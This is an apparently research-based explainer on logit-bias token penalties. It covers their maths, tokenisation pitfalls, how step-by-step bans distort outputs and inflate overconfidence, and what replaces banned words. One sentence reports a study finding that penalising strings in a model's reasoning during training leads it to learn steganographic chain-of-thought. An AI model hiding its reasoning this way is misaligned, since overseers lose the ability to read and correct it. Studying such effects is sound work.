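# Penalising a language model's words to stop a behaviour: effects on output quality and honesty

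## How a token penalty works, and what could go wrong with it

To apply a token penalty, a developer lists words that the software then makes less likely, or impossible, as a language model writes. The model itself does not change. Suppose a developer runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and nearly every reply contains "might", "perhaps" or "I think". Customers complain that it is too hesitant, and an instruction to be more direct has not helped much. The developer penalises those three expressions, and the next day's replies read as firm and clear. But it is harder to tell whether they are as good as before, because a wrong answer without "perhaps" looks just like a right one.

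### From scores to words

Language models write in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them (around 50,000 for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, and adds it to the text. The model then scores the vocabulary again for the next position.

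A token penalty subtracts a number λ from the logit z of a chosen token before the softmax. The softmax weights each token by e^z, so the penalty multiplies the chosen token's weight by e^(−λ) and leaves every other weight the same. This multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor, whatever the other logits are.

If " perhaps" has a probability of 60%, its odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A penalty of λ = 2 multiplies those odds by about 0.135, giving 0.203, so the probability falls to 0.203/1.203, or about 17%. The lost 43 percentage points go to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, making each about 2.08 times as likely as before. With λ = 1 the probability of " perhaps" would fall to 36%, and with λ = 5 to about 1%.

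The penalty leaves the other tokens in the same order, so the runner-up moves to first place whether or not it suits the sentence. The effect is also larger when the penalised token was more probable to begin with. Under the same λ = 2, a token at 1% drops to 0.14%, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise by less than 1%. A penalty on hedging words therefore barely affects most positions in a text and mainly changes those where the model was about to hedge. If the model hedges mostly where it is likely to be wrong, the penalty suppresses hedges where they are most needed.

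Developers usually encounter the penalty as a setting called logit bias, a number added to a token's logit, so a penalty of λ = 2 is a bias of −2. OpenAI's help page gives a range of −100 to 100 and demonstrates a bias of −100 with the prompt "Once upon a", whose most likely continuation is " time". With both forms of the word, with and without the leading space (tokens 640 and 2435), set to −100, the model continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. A bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10^(−44), which in practice is a hard ban. A soft penalty uses a λ small enough to leave the token possible.

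Most of that scale is too strong for subtle changes. OpenAI's other example is making the word "microwave" appear more often on a recipe site. A bias of 1, which multiplies the word's odds by about 2.7, often failed to produce it. A bias of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and produced the word too often. OpenAI settled on 5, which multiplies them by about 148.

Published figures roughly match the formula. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, reports the probabilities GPT-3 gave to possible answers when asked for the capital of France. Without a bias, " Paris" had a probability of 41%. With a bias of −1, the formula predicts 20.6%, and the reported value works out at 20.1%. The formula also predicts that the probabilities of the other tokens rise by a factor of 1.35, and the probability of " France" rose by a factor of 1.34.

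The model still answered " Paris" after that change because Latitude had set the software to always choose the most probable token, and " Paris" was still slightly more probable than the alternatives. Under that setting, a soft penalty has no visible effect until it changes which token is most probable. At −10, the model answered " paris" in lower case, which GPT-3 builds from two other tokens, " par" and "is". When Latitude penalised " par" as well, the model answered "France is a country", so the penalties had unintentionally made its answer worse.

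### The words and the behaviour

The developer with the medicines assistant wanted it to hesitate less, but the penalty only made it use three expressions less often. Hedging, apologising and refusing are behaviours that a model usually expresses in particular words, and the penalty acts only on those words.

The penalised words only partly overlap with the behaviour the penalty is meant to stop. An assistant can hedge without any word on the list, by writing "it is hard to be certain" or "some doctors advise", and it can refuse a request without "sorry" or "cannot", so the behaviour can survive in other words. The listed words also appear in sentences that don't hedge, such as "the might of the Roman army" or "what do you think?", so the penalty damages sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

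A count of the banned words is a poor measure of success, because a hard ban brings it close to zero whether or not the behaviour stops. The relevant measure is the residual behaviour rate, the share of outputs that still show the behaviour, in any words, after the penalty. Measuring this rate requires a person to read the outputs or another model to classify them.

A penalty could remove the hesitation completely and still harm the quality or honesty of the output, so the developer needs to know more than whether the residual rate is low.

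### What counts as quality, and what counts as honesty

Output quality covers fluency, diversity and task accuracy. Fluent text reads as natural and grammatical. Diverse text varies its wording, within one answer or across many. Task accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, or of programs that run. These need separate measurements because a fluent answer can still be wrong, for example by describing the wrong drug.

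Honesty is harder to define for a machine, but we can partly define it without deciding whether a model has beliefs. For the purpose of studying penalties, an answer is honest if it makes no false claims, does not hide doubt and does not evade the question. The first condition is stricter than everyday usage, since an honest person can be mistaken. Checking the second requires evidence of doubt beyond the answer's wording, which repeated sampling can provide. If a model gives seven different doses when asked the same question twenty times, there is doubt about the dose, however confidently each answer is worded.

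The third condition supports the developer's case. "It depends on many factors, and you may wish to consult a professional" contains nothing false and hides no doubt, but it can still be a way to avoid answering. A penalty improves honesty if it turns that reply into a correct dose, and worsens it if it turns the reply into a guess stated as fact. Both changes remove the hedge, so they look the same from the outside.

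A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "probably" or "I think". Its value to a reader depends on calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often its statements are right. For example:

- An assistant writes "I am 80% sure" before 100 answers, and 80 of them are right: it is well calibrated.
- It writes the same before another 100 answers, and 55 of them are right: it is overconfident.

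Researchers score that gap in several ways, but simple counting can show the damage a word ban can do. In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers. It states 60 of them plainly, and 57 of those are right. It puts "I think" before the other 40, and 22 of those are right. A regular user learns that plain answers are right 95% of the time and that answers with "I think" should be looked up.

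Suppose the developer now bans "I think" and nothing else changes. All 100 answers are plain, and 79 are still right, so a test of accuracy would find no harm. But confident errors (wrong answers given without a hedge) have risen from 3 to 21, and the user who still expects 95% of plain answers to be right now trusts them too much.

The example assumes that the assistant hedged mostly on its weaker answers. If it had said "I think" equally often with right and wrong answers, the phrase would not have helped the user tell them apart, and removing it would have done no harm. Blocking the phrase might also lead the model to use a different hedge or give a different answer. Finding out which of these happens with a given model requires measurement.

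### Where token penalties come from

Token penalties began as a way to reduce repetition. Keskar and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty in 2019, which divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a constant α greater than one. Welleck and colleagues (2020) applied the idea during training. Their method, unlikelihood training, penalises the model whenever it gives probability to an unwanted token. This changes the model's weights, so no list of tokens is needed when it generates text. Word bans reached the general public through AI Dungeon. About six months into the test release of GPT-3, Latitude, the game's developer, described how players could ban words from their stories, such as "suddenly", which tended to come just before the player's death. The software looked up every form of the word that had its own token (" suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly") and set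 the logit bias of each to −100.

Subtracting a fixed penalty of λ = 2 from a token's logit cuts its odds by the same factor whatever the logit is. A repetition penalty that divides the logit by α = 1.5 takes 2 off a logit of 6 but only 1 off a logit of 3, and it would raise a negative logit. Results for a repetition penalty are therefore only a rough guide to the effects of a fixed λ.

*Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) gives an early example of an unintended side effect. It tested the repetition penalty on GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards. Without the penalty, the model took the most probable token every time and looped badly. The penalty raised the diversity score from 20% to 99%, and the score on MAUVE, which compares machine text with human text, from 27% to 81%. But too large a penalty can cut sentences short. It makes words already used less likely, so the invisible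 token that ends the text becomes relatively more likely, even though the penalty doesn't target it, and the model stops early. When Zhu and colleagues limited the penalty to recent tokens and corrected for length, the texts grew from about 86 to 94 tokens and the MAUVE score reached 95%.

### Which models still accept a penalty

In late 2026, a model may not accept a penalty at all. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, still lists logit bias, but with a warning that support for parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service, lists logit bias as unsupported for the reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.5 in its May 2026 documentation.

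It is unclear whether logit bias works on GPT-6. When reasoning is on, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove several related settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off. The guide does not list logit bias among the settings to remove, but it does not confirm that it works either. For stock phrases, OpenAI suggests instead a prompt that tells the model to avoid "delve", "it's worth noting", "genuinely" and many others.

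A prompted word ban, which tells the model not to use certain words, works differently from a decoding penalty. The model reads the ban as part of its prompt and may follow it fully, partly or not at all. A decoding penalty changes the logits directly, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Trained suppression, such as unlikelihood training, changes the model's weights. All three can produce an assistant that never writes "perhaps", but a result from one method is weak evidence about the others.

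Anthropic offers a layer that lets code written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores logit bias, and most unsupported settings produce no error message. A developer who moves an application across could therefore believe that a penalty was in force when it wasn't.

Google has also restricted similar settings. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom temperatures and returns an error for custom frequency and presence penalties, which are related to the repetition penalty. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a post on Google's developer forum, O_P asked for logit bias in the Gemini interface, partly to ban clichés. Someone replied, promising to pass this on as a feature request.

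Models with downloadable weights are the dependable option because whoever runs the model also controls how logits are turned into words. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running such models. Its *Sampling Parameters* documentation lists logit bias, a setting for banned words, and a setting that restricts the model to a permitted set of tokens. Developers who need a more complex rule, such as a penalty that applies only in part of an answer, can write their own code to alter the logits. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* explains how to do this with vLLM, which loads the custom code once at startup and calls it for every batch of requests.

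With any of these services, it is worth checking that the penalty does anything before studying its effects. A quick test is to ban " the" and ask for a paragraph about the weather. If the paragraph is still full of "the", the setting is not working.

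## Choosing the tokens and the strength of the penalty

Even a test ban on " the" takes some care, because "The" at the start of a sentence is a separate token that the ban doesn't block. Penalising a list of hedges takes more care, because the developer has to decide which phrases express the behaviour, find the tokens that can spell them, and then set the strength of the penalty.

### Listing the phrases

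The developer of the medicines assistant took three expressions from customers' complaints. A few hundred of the assistant's own answers would give a better list. Someone marks the sentences that hedge, then counts how often each phrase appears in those sentences and in the others. In answers about medicines, "perhaps" will nearly always be a hedge. "May" is riskier to penalise because it can also give permission, as in "you may take two tablets".

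Comparing a model's output with human writing can help identify which stock phrases to penalise. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model they studied and divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human text. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the output of Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's downloadable models, as in human writing, and "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as common. The lists of overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families, so a list made for one model may fit another badly.

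This kind of ratio is less useful for hedges. Doctors hedge more than novelists, so the human text would have to be the same type as the assistant's answers. Even then, a model could hedge exactly as often as a doctor but on the wrong questions, and customers would still complain despite a ratio of 1.

### Finding every token that can spell them

One word usually has several tokens, as Latitude's ban on "suddenly" showed, and it is easy to miss one. In March 2023, a user named AI.Dev posted *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning* on OpenAI's developer forum. AI.Dev had set the token "model" (number 2590) to −100 and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to introduce itself, but the reply still contained the phrase "AI language model". The bias was working, but the word in the reply was " model" with a leading space, which is a different token (number 1646).

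AI.Dev then asked for a joke, with the randomness turned off, and banned one form of "red" after another:

- With "red" banned, the joke began "Why did the tomato turn red?", because the word there was " red".
- With " red" banned, the tomato turned "bright-red". The hyphenated "-red" is a token too.
- With both " red" and "-red" banned, it turned "bright pink".

Tokens that look the same on the page can also lead a model to different answers. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta, has one token for "culture" and another for " culture", with a leading space. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked the 8-billion-parameter version to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5. The model gave a different rating when they restricted its output to digits with a leading space than when they restricted it to digits without one. So a penalty list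 that misses a variant of a word may leave the word in the text and also push the model towards a form it handles less well.

Punctuation can need the longest lists. Sam Paech's *squash the em-dash*, a short script for the model chatgpt-4o-latest, sets 54 tokens to −100 to remove the em dash. Of these, 24 join a dash to the word that follows, as in "—and", "—but" and "—including". Others join it to a line break, a comma, a closing bracket or a quotation mark, and some are runs of several dashes. The list also covers the en dash and the horizontal bar, since the model could otherwise switch to those. Penalising the en dash is a drawback for a medicines assistant, because it is the normal mark in a range such as "2–4 tablets".

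A short program can build the list by decoding every token in the vocabulary and keeping those that contain the target word, ignoring capitals. Someone then has to check the results, because a search for "might" will also return " mighty" if that has its own token. Token numbers are specific to one vocabulary, so a developer who moves to a model with a different vocabulary must run the search again. The old list will still load, but it will penalise whatever tokens have those numbers in the new vocabulary.

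### Words made of several tokens

Many words are split into several tokens, and a common shortcut is to penalise the first one. Paech and colleagues show that this can block other words too. If a vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "cat" blocks every word that begins with that token, including "cat" itself. Banning "atonic" would do less damage, but a model that had already written "cat" as the start of "catatonic" couldn't finish the word.

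*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a dead end. The rule is that no word may have more than five letters, and the model has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Each token followed the rule when the model chose it, but now there is no good way to finish the word.

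Phrases have the same difficulty. "I think" is at least two tokens, and a logit bias on " think" applies to every use of the word. Blocking " think" only after " I" requires either custom code that checks the preceding token or backtracking, which acts only after the whole phrase has appeared.

### Other ways to spell the same word

A model can also write a banned word in smaller pieces. If " perhaps" has its own token, the model might still write it as " per" followed by "haps", or one character at a time. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. With its leading space, " perhaps" has eight characters and seven places to cut, which allows 128 token sequences if the vocabulary contains all the pieces.

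Without a ban, these alternatives hardly matter, because the softmax usually gives each of them very little probability, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes the probability as concentrated on the usual spelling, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the usual spelling accounts for nearly all of a text's probability.

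A hard ban on a token removes only that exact spelling, and the model is more likely to spell the word another way if the banned token was very probable. Suppose " perhaps" has a probability of 60% and " per" has 0.05%. Banning " perhaps" raises " per" to only 0.125%, so the model will almost always write something else. If " perhaps" instead has 99.9% and " per" still has 0.05%, the ban leaves only 0.1% for all other tokens. " per" makes up half of that, so its probability rises to 50%. Latitude's test produced a milder version of this effect, in which GPT-3 replaced the penalised " Paris" with " par" and "is".

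When all the usual spellings are blocked, the model can start to produce garbled text. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B summarise the history of artificial intelligence and blocked every token containing the letter "a". The output included "computionl modeles" and, in places, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A letter ban is much harsher than a ban on three hedges, so this example shows the kind of failure to look for, but not how often it will occur.

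Adding the pieces to the list brings back the "catatonic" problem. In a medicines assistant, for example, a ban on " per" would block "three times per day". It is usually better to leave the pieces off the list, search the finished text for the banned word, and act only if it keeps appearing.

### A ban at each step and a choice among whole answers

Applying the ban one token at a time has a further side effect, even when the token list is complete and precise. In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the model begins its answer with "I" (60%) or "Paris" (40%). The next word after "I" is "think" (90%) or "know" (10%). Without a penalty, 54% of answers begin "I think", 6% "I know", and 40% "Paris".

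If the developer bans "think", the model still starts with "I" 60% of the time, because the ban doesn't change the first step. Only "know" is left at the second step, so all of those answers become "I know". If the developer instead lets the model write freely and throws away each answer that contains "think", 46 of every 100 answers remain, and 6 of those 46 (13%) begin "I know".

| Answer begins | No penalty | "think" banned at each step | Answers with "think" discarded |
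|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| "I know" | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| "Paris" | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Both methods remove "I think" completely, but discarding answers keeps the rest in their original proportions, with "Paris" between six and seven times as common as "I know". The step-by-step ban makes "I know" ten times as common as it was, although the model's confidence has not increased.

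A word ban could lead to overconfidence in this way, though this is not a measured effect. It looks stark with these numbers because "know" is the only alternative to "think". A real model could also continue with "I believe" or "I'm not certain", and the ban would raise the probabilities of those continuations in proportion too.

Blocking tokens one step at a time is known to distort a model's output. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90% of its strings did. They then blocked, at each step, any token that broke a simple grammar, which allowed every five-digit string starting with 1 but only one starting with 0, namely 00000. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

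Park and colleagues also give the exact correction. The probability of each possible next token should be proportional to

P(token) × c(token)

where P is the model's own probability and c is the chance that the model, left to write freely from there, would produce a text that obeys the rule. In the invented example c is 0.1 for "I", since 90% of those answers go on to "think", and 1 for "Paris". The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which scale to 13% and 87%, the same as discarding. A step-by-step ban in effect sets c to 1 for any token from which a legal continuation exists, however unlikely the model is to take it.

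Banning a word can make its replacement common even if the model rarely chose that replacement before. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a model that writes two letters, where "AA" is forbidden and all of its probability moves to "AB". Even if "B" originally followed "A" only once in 10,000 times, "AB" would then make up half of all outputs. Similarly, if only "think" and "know" could follow "I", and "know" did so once in 10,000 times, banning "think" would still produce "I know" in 60% of answers.

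A developer can find where a ban changes the output most by logging Z, a quantity Lipkin and colleagues use for the total probability of the permitted tokens at a given step. Under a step-by-step ban, the probability of any surviving answer is its original probability divided by the Z of each step in turn. For example, if "I know" had an original probability of 0.06 and the Z values of its steps multiply to 0.1, its new probability is 0.6. A Z near 1 means the ban barely changed that step, while a Z of 0.1 means the model would have chosen a permitted token only one time in ten without the ban. The developer can then read the sentences that contain low-Z steps.

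### What it costs to correct the distortion

Discarding whole answers, which researchers call rejection sampling, is exact and needs no access to the logits. The number of attempts it takes depends on how often the banned phrase turns up. In the invented example, the model needs about 2.2 attempts per usable answer. For longer texts, Melcer and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if each token has a chance p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens takes on average 1/(1 − p)^d attempts. At p = 1%, an answer of 200 tokens takes about 7.5 attempts, and one of 500 tokens takes about 152. Strict formats take even more attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) needed test files for a database program in a fixed grammar, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts by Llama 3.1 8B were valid.

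Several methods try to approximate the exact result with less computation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, records each failed attempt and subtracts its probability before the next one, so the model never repeats a failure. It eventually reaches the correct distribution, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that it can take thousands of samples to start converging. On their database task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain step-by-step blocking. Their alternative starts from a permitted text, rewrites it from a randomly chosen point, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its probability under the model. Each round requires generating part of the text again.

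Melcer and colleagues proposed a compromise that usually goes back only part of the way after a failure. They compared it with the other methods on a simulated model that is equally likely to write any of the 27 three-letter strings made from A, B and C. Distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Method | Distance from correct distribution, 2 strings banned | Model calls per token, 2 banned | Model calls per token, 25 banned |
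|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step ban | 0.043 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Melcer and colleagues | 0.016 | 1.01 | 2.65 |
| ASAp | 0.001 | 1.04 | 5.70 |

Banning only a few tokens therefore does little harm to accuracy, and a short list of hedges is closer to that case than to banning many tokens, at least for short answers.

Another family of methods, sequential Monte Carlo, runs several drafts side by side, drops those heading for dead ends and copies the promising ones. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) timed two versions on Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. The simple version, which blocks any token that cannot lead to a legal text within the length limit, took 1.10 times as long per token as unconstrained writing, against 1.08 for ordinary blocking. A version that also estimates how likely each legal ending is took 3.11 to 10.2 times as long.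 With 16 drafts, it raised accuracy on a test of calling software functions from 69.7% to about 71.5%.

More recent work does more of the work in training, before the model generates text. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a small correction trained on 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) train the model itself to do better when a grammar constrains its output.

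These methods come from work on code, database queries and other strict formats, so their accuracy gains are weak evidence about hedging. Most of them need access to the model's probabilities at every step. A developer who sets a logit bias through a commercial interface gets a penalty that is applied at each step without correction.

### Hard ban or soft penalty

A soft penalty reduces the distortion without removing it. With λ = 2 in the invented example, "think" falls from 90% to 55% of the continuations after "I", and "know" rises from 10% to 45%. As a result, the share of answers beginning "I know" rises from 6% to 27%. Applying the same penalty once to each whole answer containing "think" would have raised that share to 11%.

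The main argument for a soft penalty is that the listed word is sometimes the right one. Paech and colleagues want to suppress "tapestry", which language models overuse, but still allow it when a user asks for an essay about tapestries. Their software multiplies the token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s runs from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to λ ≈ 23s. When s is below 1, the model can still choose a penalised token if it is far more probable than any alternative. The medicines assistant likewise needs to be able to write "might" when a user asks it to quote a leaflet that contains the word.

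A hard ban can also make the output unusable. In *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, a software developer's account of tests run in July 2026, a bias of −100 on a long list of words made DeepSeek V4 Flash drop every one of them and then repeat the same text until it hit the length limit. At −8, the model wrote usable prose, but 180 of the 264 listed words in the eight articles it was editing remained.

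That is a surprisingly weak result for a penalty that divides a token's odds by almost 3,000, and the task is a likely reason. A model copying an article with light edits may give the next word a probability of 99.99%, which λ = 8 would lower only to 77%. The same penalty would lower a word at 60% to 0.05%. One of the eight rewrites also lost the hedge "appears", which turned a qualified observation into a plain assertion. This is a single case, but it is the kind of damage that the developer of the medicines assistant should worry about.

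So the strength has to come from the model's own probabilities in the task at hand. To bring a token from probability p down to q, the penalty must be

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

Reducing the probability of " perhaps" from 60% to 5% takes λ ≈ 3.3, and reducing it from 99% to 5% takes about 7.5. Where the interface returns token probabilities, a developer can estimate p from a sample of ordinary answers, at the places where the hedge appears. The formula gives only a starting value, which the developer must adjust through trials on real questions, because every replaced word changes what the model writes next. In the DeepSeek tests, strengthening the penalty from −4 to −12 did not consistently remove more words.

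A soft penalty is the better starting point for hedges. A hard ban makes sense when a token is never right in the application and the model has good alternatives, such as commas in place of em dashes.

### Checking that the provider applies the bias

The penalty works only if the provider supports the parameter, and documentation is not a reliable guide to whether it does. *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* reports test requests to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the three versions of GPT-5.6. All nine returned an "unsupported parameter" error, although OpenAI's reference page still lists the parameter.

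The same author also used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. On July 29, 2026, it listed 115 of them as accepting logit bias. One provider's version of Qwen, a downloadable model from Alibaba, was on that list but rejected every request that contained a bias. A provider running GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable model, accepted a bias of −100 and ignored it, which is harder to notice than an error message. OpenRouter may also send requests for the same model to different providers on different days. For the DeepSeek tests, the author therefore fixed the provider, switched off the automatic fallback to others, required support for every parameter, and tested a hard ban before relying on the route.

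AI.Dev's complaint showed that a ban can fail either because the provider ignores the bias or because the list misses a variant of the word. To tell which, a developer can set one unusual token to +100, which OpenAI describes as forcing exclusive selection of that token, and limit the reply to five tokens. If the reply consists of that token alone, the provider is applying the bias, and any banned word that still appears suggests the list is missing a variant. The check is worth repeating after each change of model or provider.

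If the provider doesn't let you bias tokens, you can still avoid the phrase by discarding answers that contain it and asking again. This takes extra calls, but not many if the answers are short and only occasionally contain "I think", and it avoids the jump in "I know" that the penalty causes.

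## What takes the place of the blocked words

When a penalty blocks "I think", the model finishes the sentence with other tokens that were likely at that point. The medicines assistant could state the correct dose plainly, use another hedge or give a wrong dose.

### Five kinds of replacement

Replacements fall into five kinds, and all of them have turned up in real tests.

| Replacement | Blocked | What the model wrote |
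|---|---|---|
| A synonym | "red", in a joke about a tomato | "bright pink" |
| A variant form | " Paris" | " paris" |
| The same behaviour in other words | " sorry", in a refusal | "I'm afraid I cannot" |
| An evasive answer | " Paris" and " par" | "France is a country" |
| A false answer | The forbidden words on a game card for "semolina" | A description of a salty drop of liquid |

Replacing a blocked word with a synonym changes little besides the wording. Using "pink" instead of "red" changes the meaning slightly, but AI.Dev's joke still works. Whether a synonym counts as a success depends on the developer's aim. A developer who is tired of seeing "tapestry" in every story will be happy with "cloth", but replacing "perhaps" with "possibly" doesn't reduce hedging.

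A variant form is the same word in a different spelling, such as the " paris" that Latitude got from GPT-3. A search for the exact word misses it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompted bans, uses a measure that catches most variants. It adds up the probabilities of all the forms v in which a word could begin the answer:

P(word) = Σ_v P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

For "Paris" there are six forms: "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a leading space. The second factor, the chance that no letter or digit comes directly after the form, excludes longer words such as "Parisian". A developer who computes this sum with and without the penalty can see whether the ban removed the word or only changed its spelling. The sum covers only the first word of an answer and would miss a hyphenated form such as "-red".

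The " sorry" example comes from a reply in AI.Dev's forum thread. A user asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a person's phone number. Without a ban, the model apologised, said it had no access to personal information, and reminded the user about privacy. With " sorry" set to −100, it wrote "I'm afraid I cannot provide you with a phone number" and gave privacy as its only reason. The user had hoped to get rid of the standard refusal and noted that it had only changed form.

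The explanation changed along with the apology. The original reply mentioned a limit on what the model could look up, while the new one mentioned only an objection to looking things up. This may be chance, since there is only one output from each setting, but it is a reason to read the whole answer after banning a word, not just the sentence that used to contain it.

Prompted bans show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audits AI companions, which are chatbots with an assigned personality, whose instructions forbade poetic expression and listed particular words to avoid. The listed words were 16 to 19 times rarer per utterance than in a set of conversations without the ban. Some of the poetic style remained, although the developers had tightened the rules against it twice during piloting. Ellipses, which the instructions also forbade by name, still appeared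 in 13.0% of the characters' reactive responses. The study covers one downloadable model.

*Where the Evidence Lives* also shows that a stock phrase may come from the prompt rather than the model. Of 184 entries in which the characters wrote about themselves, 99.5% opened with one of two phrases. The prompt contained both phrases as example openings, but until it was inspected, the repetition looked like a habit of the underlying model. A developer who finds a phrase everywhere should search the prompt for it before penalising any tokens.

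A text can also stay close to a forbidden topic without naming it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave 136 writing prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", to Llama 3.1 8B, covering 17 concepts. The concept was named in 10.0% of texts when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. Yet the texts written under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than those written without it, by 0.012 on a similarity score (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

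That effect is small, and a ban in the prompt mentions the concept to the model, which a decoding penalty does not, so the study is weak evidence about logit bias. It does show that a text can contain none of the forbidden words and still be about the forbidden thing.

Penalising particular strings in a model's reasoning during training can similarly lead it to use other strings instead, as *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports.

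An evasive answer contains nothing false but does not answer the question. Latitude calls "France is a country" the wrong answer, although the sentence is true. Before any penalty, GPT-3 gave the correct answer a clear lead, but the alternatives were nearly tied. As the first token, " France" had a probability of 1.92%, " The" had 1.89% and " fr" had 1.79%. Once the penalties had suppressed " Paris" and " par", its small lead over the other alternatives put " France" first, and the rest of the sentence followed from it.

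Readers can see that "France is a country" is unhelpful, but a false answer is worse because it can look exactly like a good one. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had language models play the word game Taboo in Italian. With the forbidden words blocked, Gemma 3 4B gave a fluent but wrong description of *semolino* (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, that comes away from its source like a tear.

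The ban may not have caused that mistake. Under a different method of suppression, the same model described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin, so it may not have learned the word's meaning. Only an answer to the same question without the penalty can show whether the ban was responsible, so a developer should always collect answers with and without the penalty.

### The Taboo study

In the game Taboo, a player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using any word on a forbidden list. The game suits the study of word bans because it tests both whether the player avoids the forbidden words and whether the replacements still help others guess the target.

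Candussio and colleagues copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game and asked for descriptions of up to 30 words. They used Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran with its reasoning on and off. They compared four ways of suppressing the forbidden words with a baseline in which the model knew nothing of the list:

- A prompted ban listed the words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
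- A ban in advance set the logits of matching tokens to minus infinity for the whole description.
- Backtracking let the model write, checked each complete word against the list, and returned to the start of any offending word to choose again.
- Internal steering changed the model's activity as it wrote. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the internal feature that responded to it most strongly, and the software pushed the model away from those features. They tried this only on Gemma.

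The ban in advance was imprecise because it blocked any token that was the beginning of a forbidden stem or that began with one, an average of 469 tokens per card. On the card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, the forbidden entries included the phrase *per la miseria*. Because the phrase contains *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"), the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the word for "width", *larghezza*. Backtracking left all of these available until the model completed a forbidden word.

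To find out whether the descriptions worked, the researchers gave each one to a judge model, without the target word or the list. They then checked whether the first token of the target was among the ten tokens that the judge considered most likely to come next. Both models served as judges. For Gemma's descriptions, the results were:

| Method | Descriptions that obeyed the rules | Target in top ten, Gemma as judge | Target in top ten, gpt-oss as judge |
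|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompted ban | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ban in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The decoding bans fell short of 100% because a description also failed if it contained the target word. With Gemma this was rare. With gpt-oss-20b it was common enough to count as a side effect of the bans:

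| Method | Obeyed the rules, reasoning off | Contained the target, reasoning off | Obeyed the rules, reasoning on | Contained the target, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 12.9% | 34.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted ban | 72.2% | 3.1% | 97.4% | 2.1% |
| Ban in advance | 82.5% | 17.5% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 82.0% | 17.5% | 87.1% | 12.4% |

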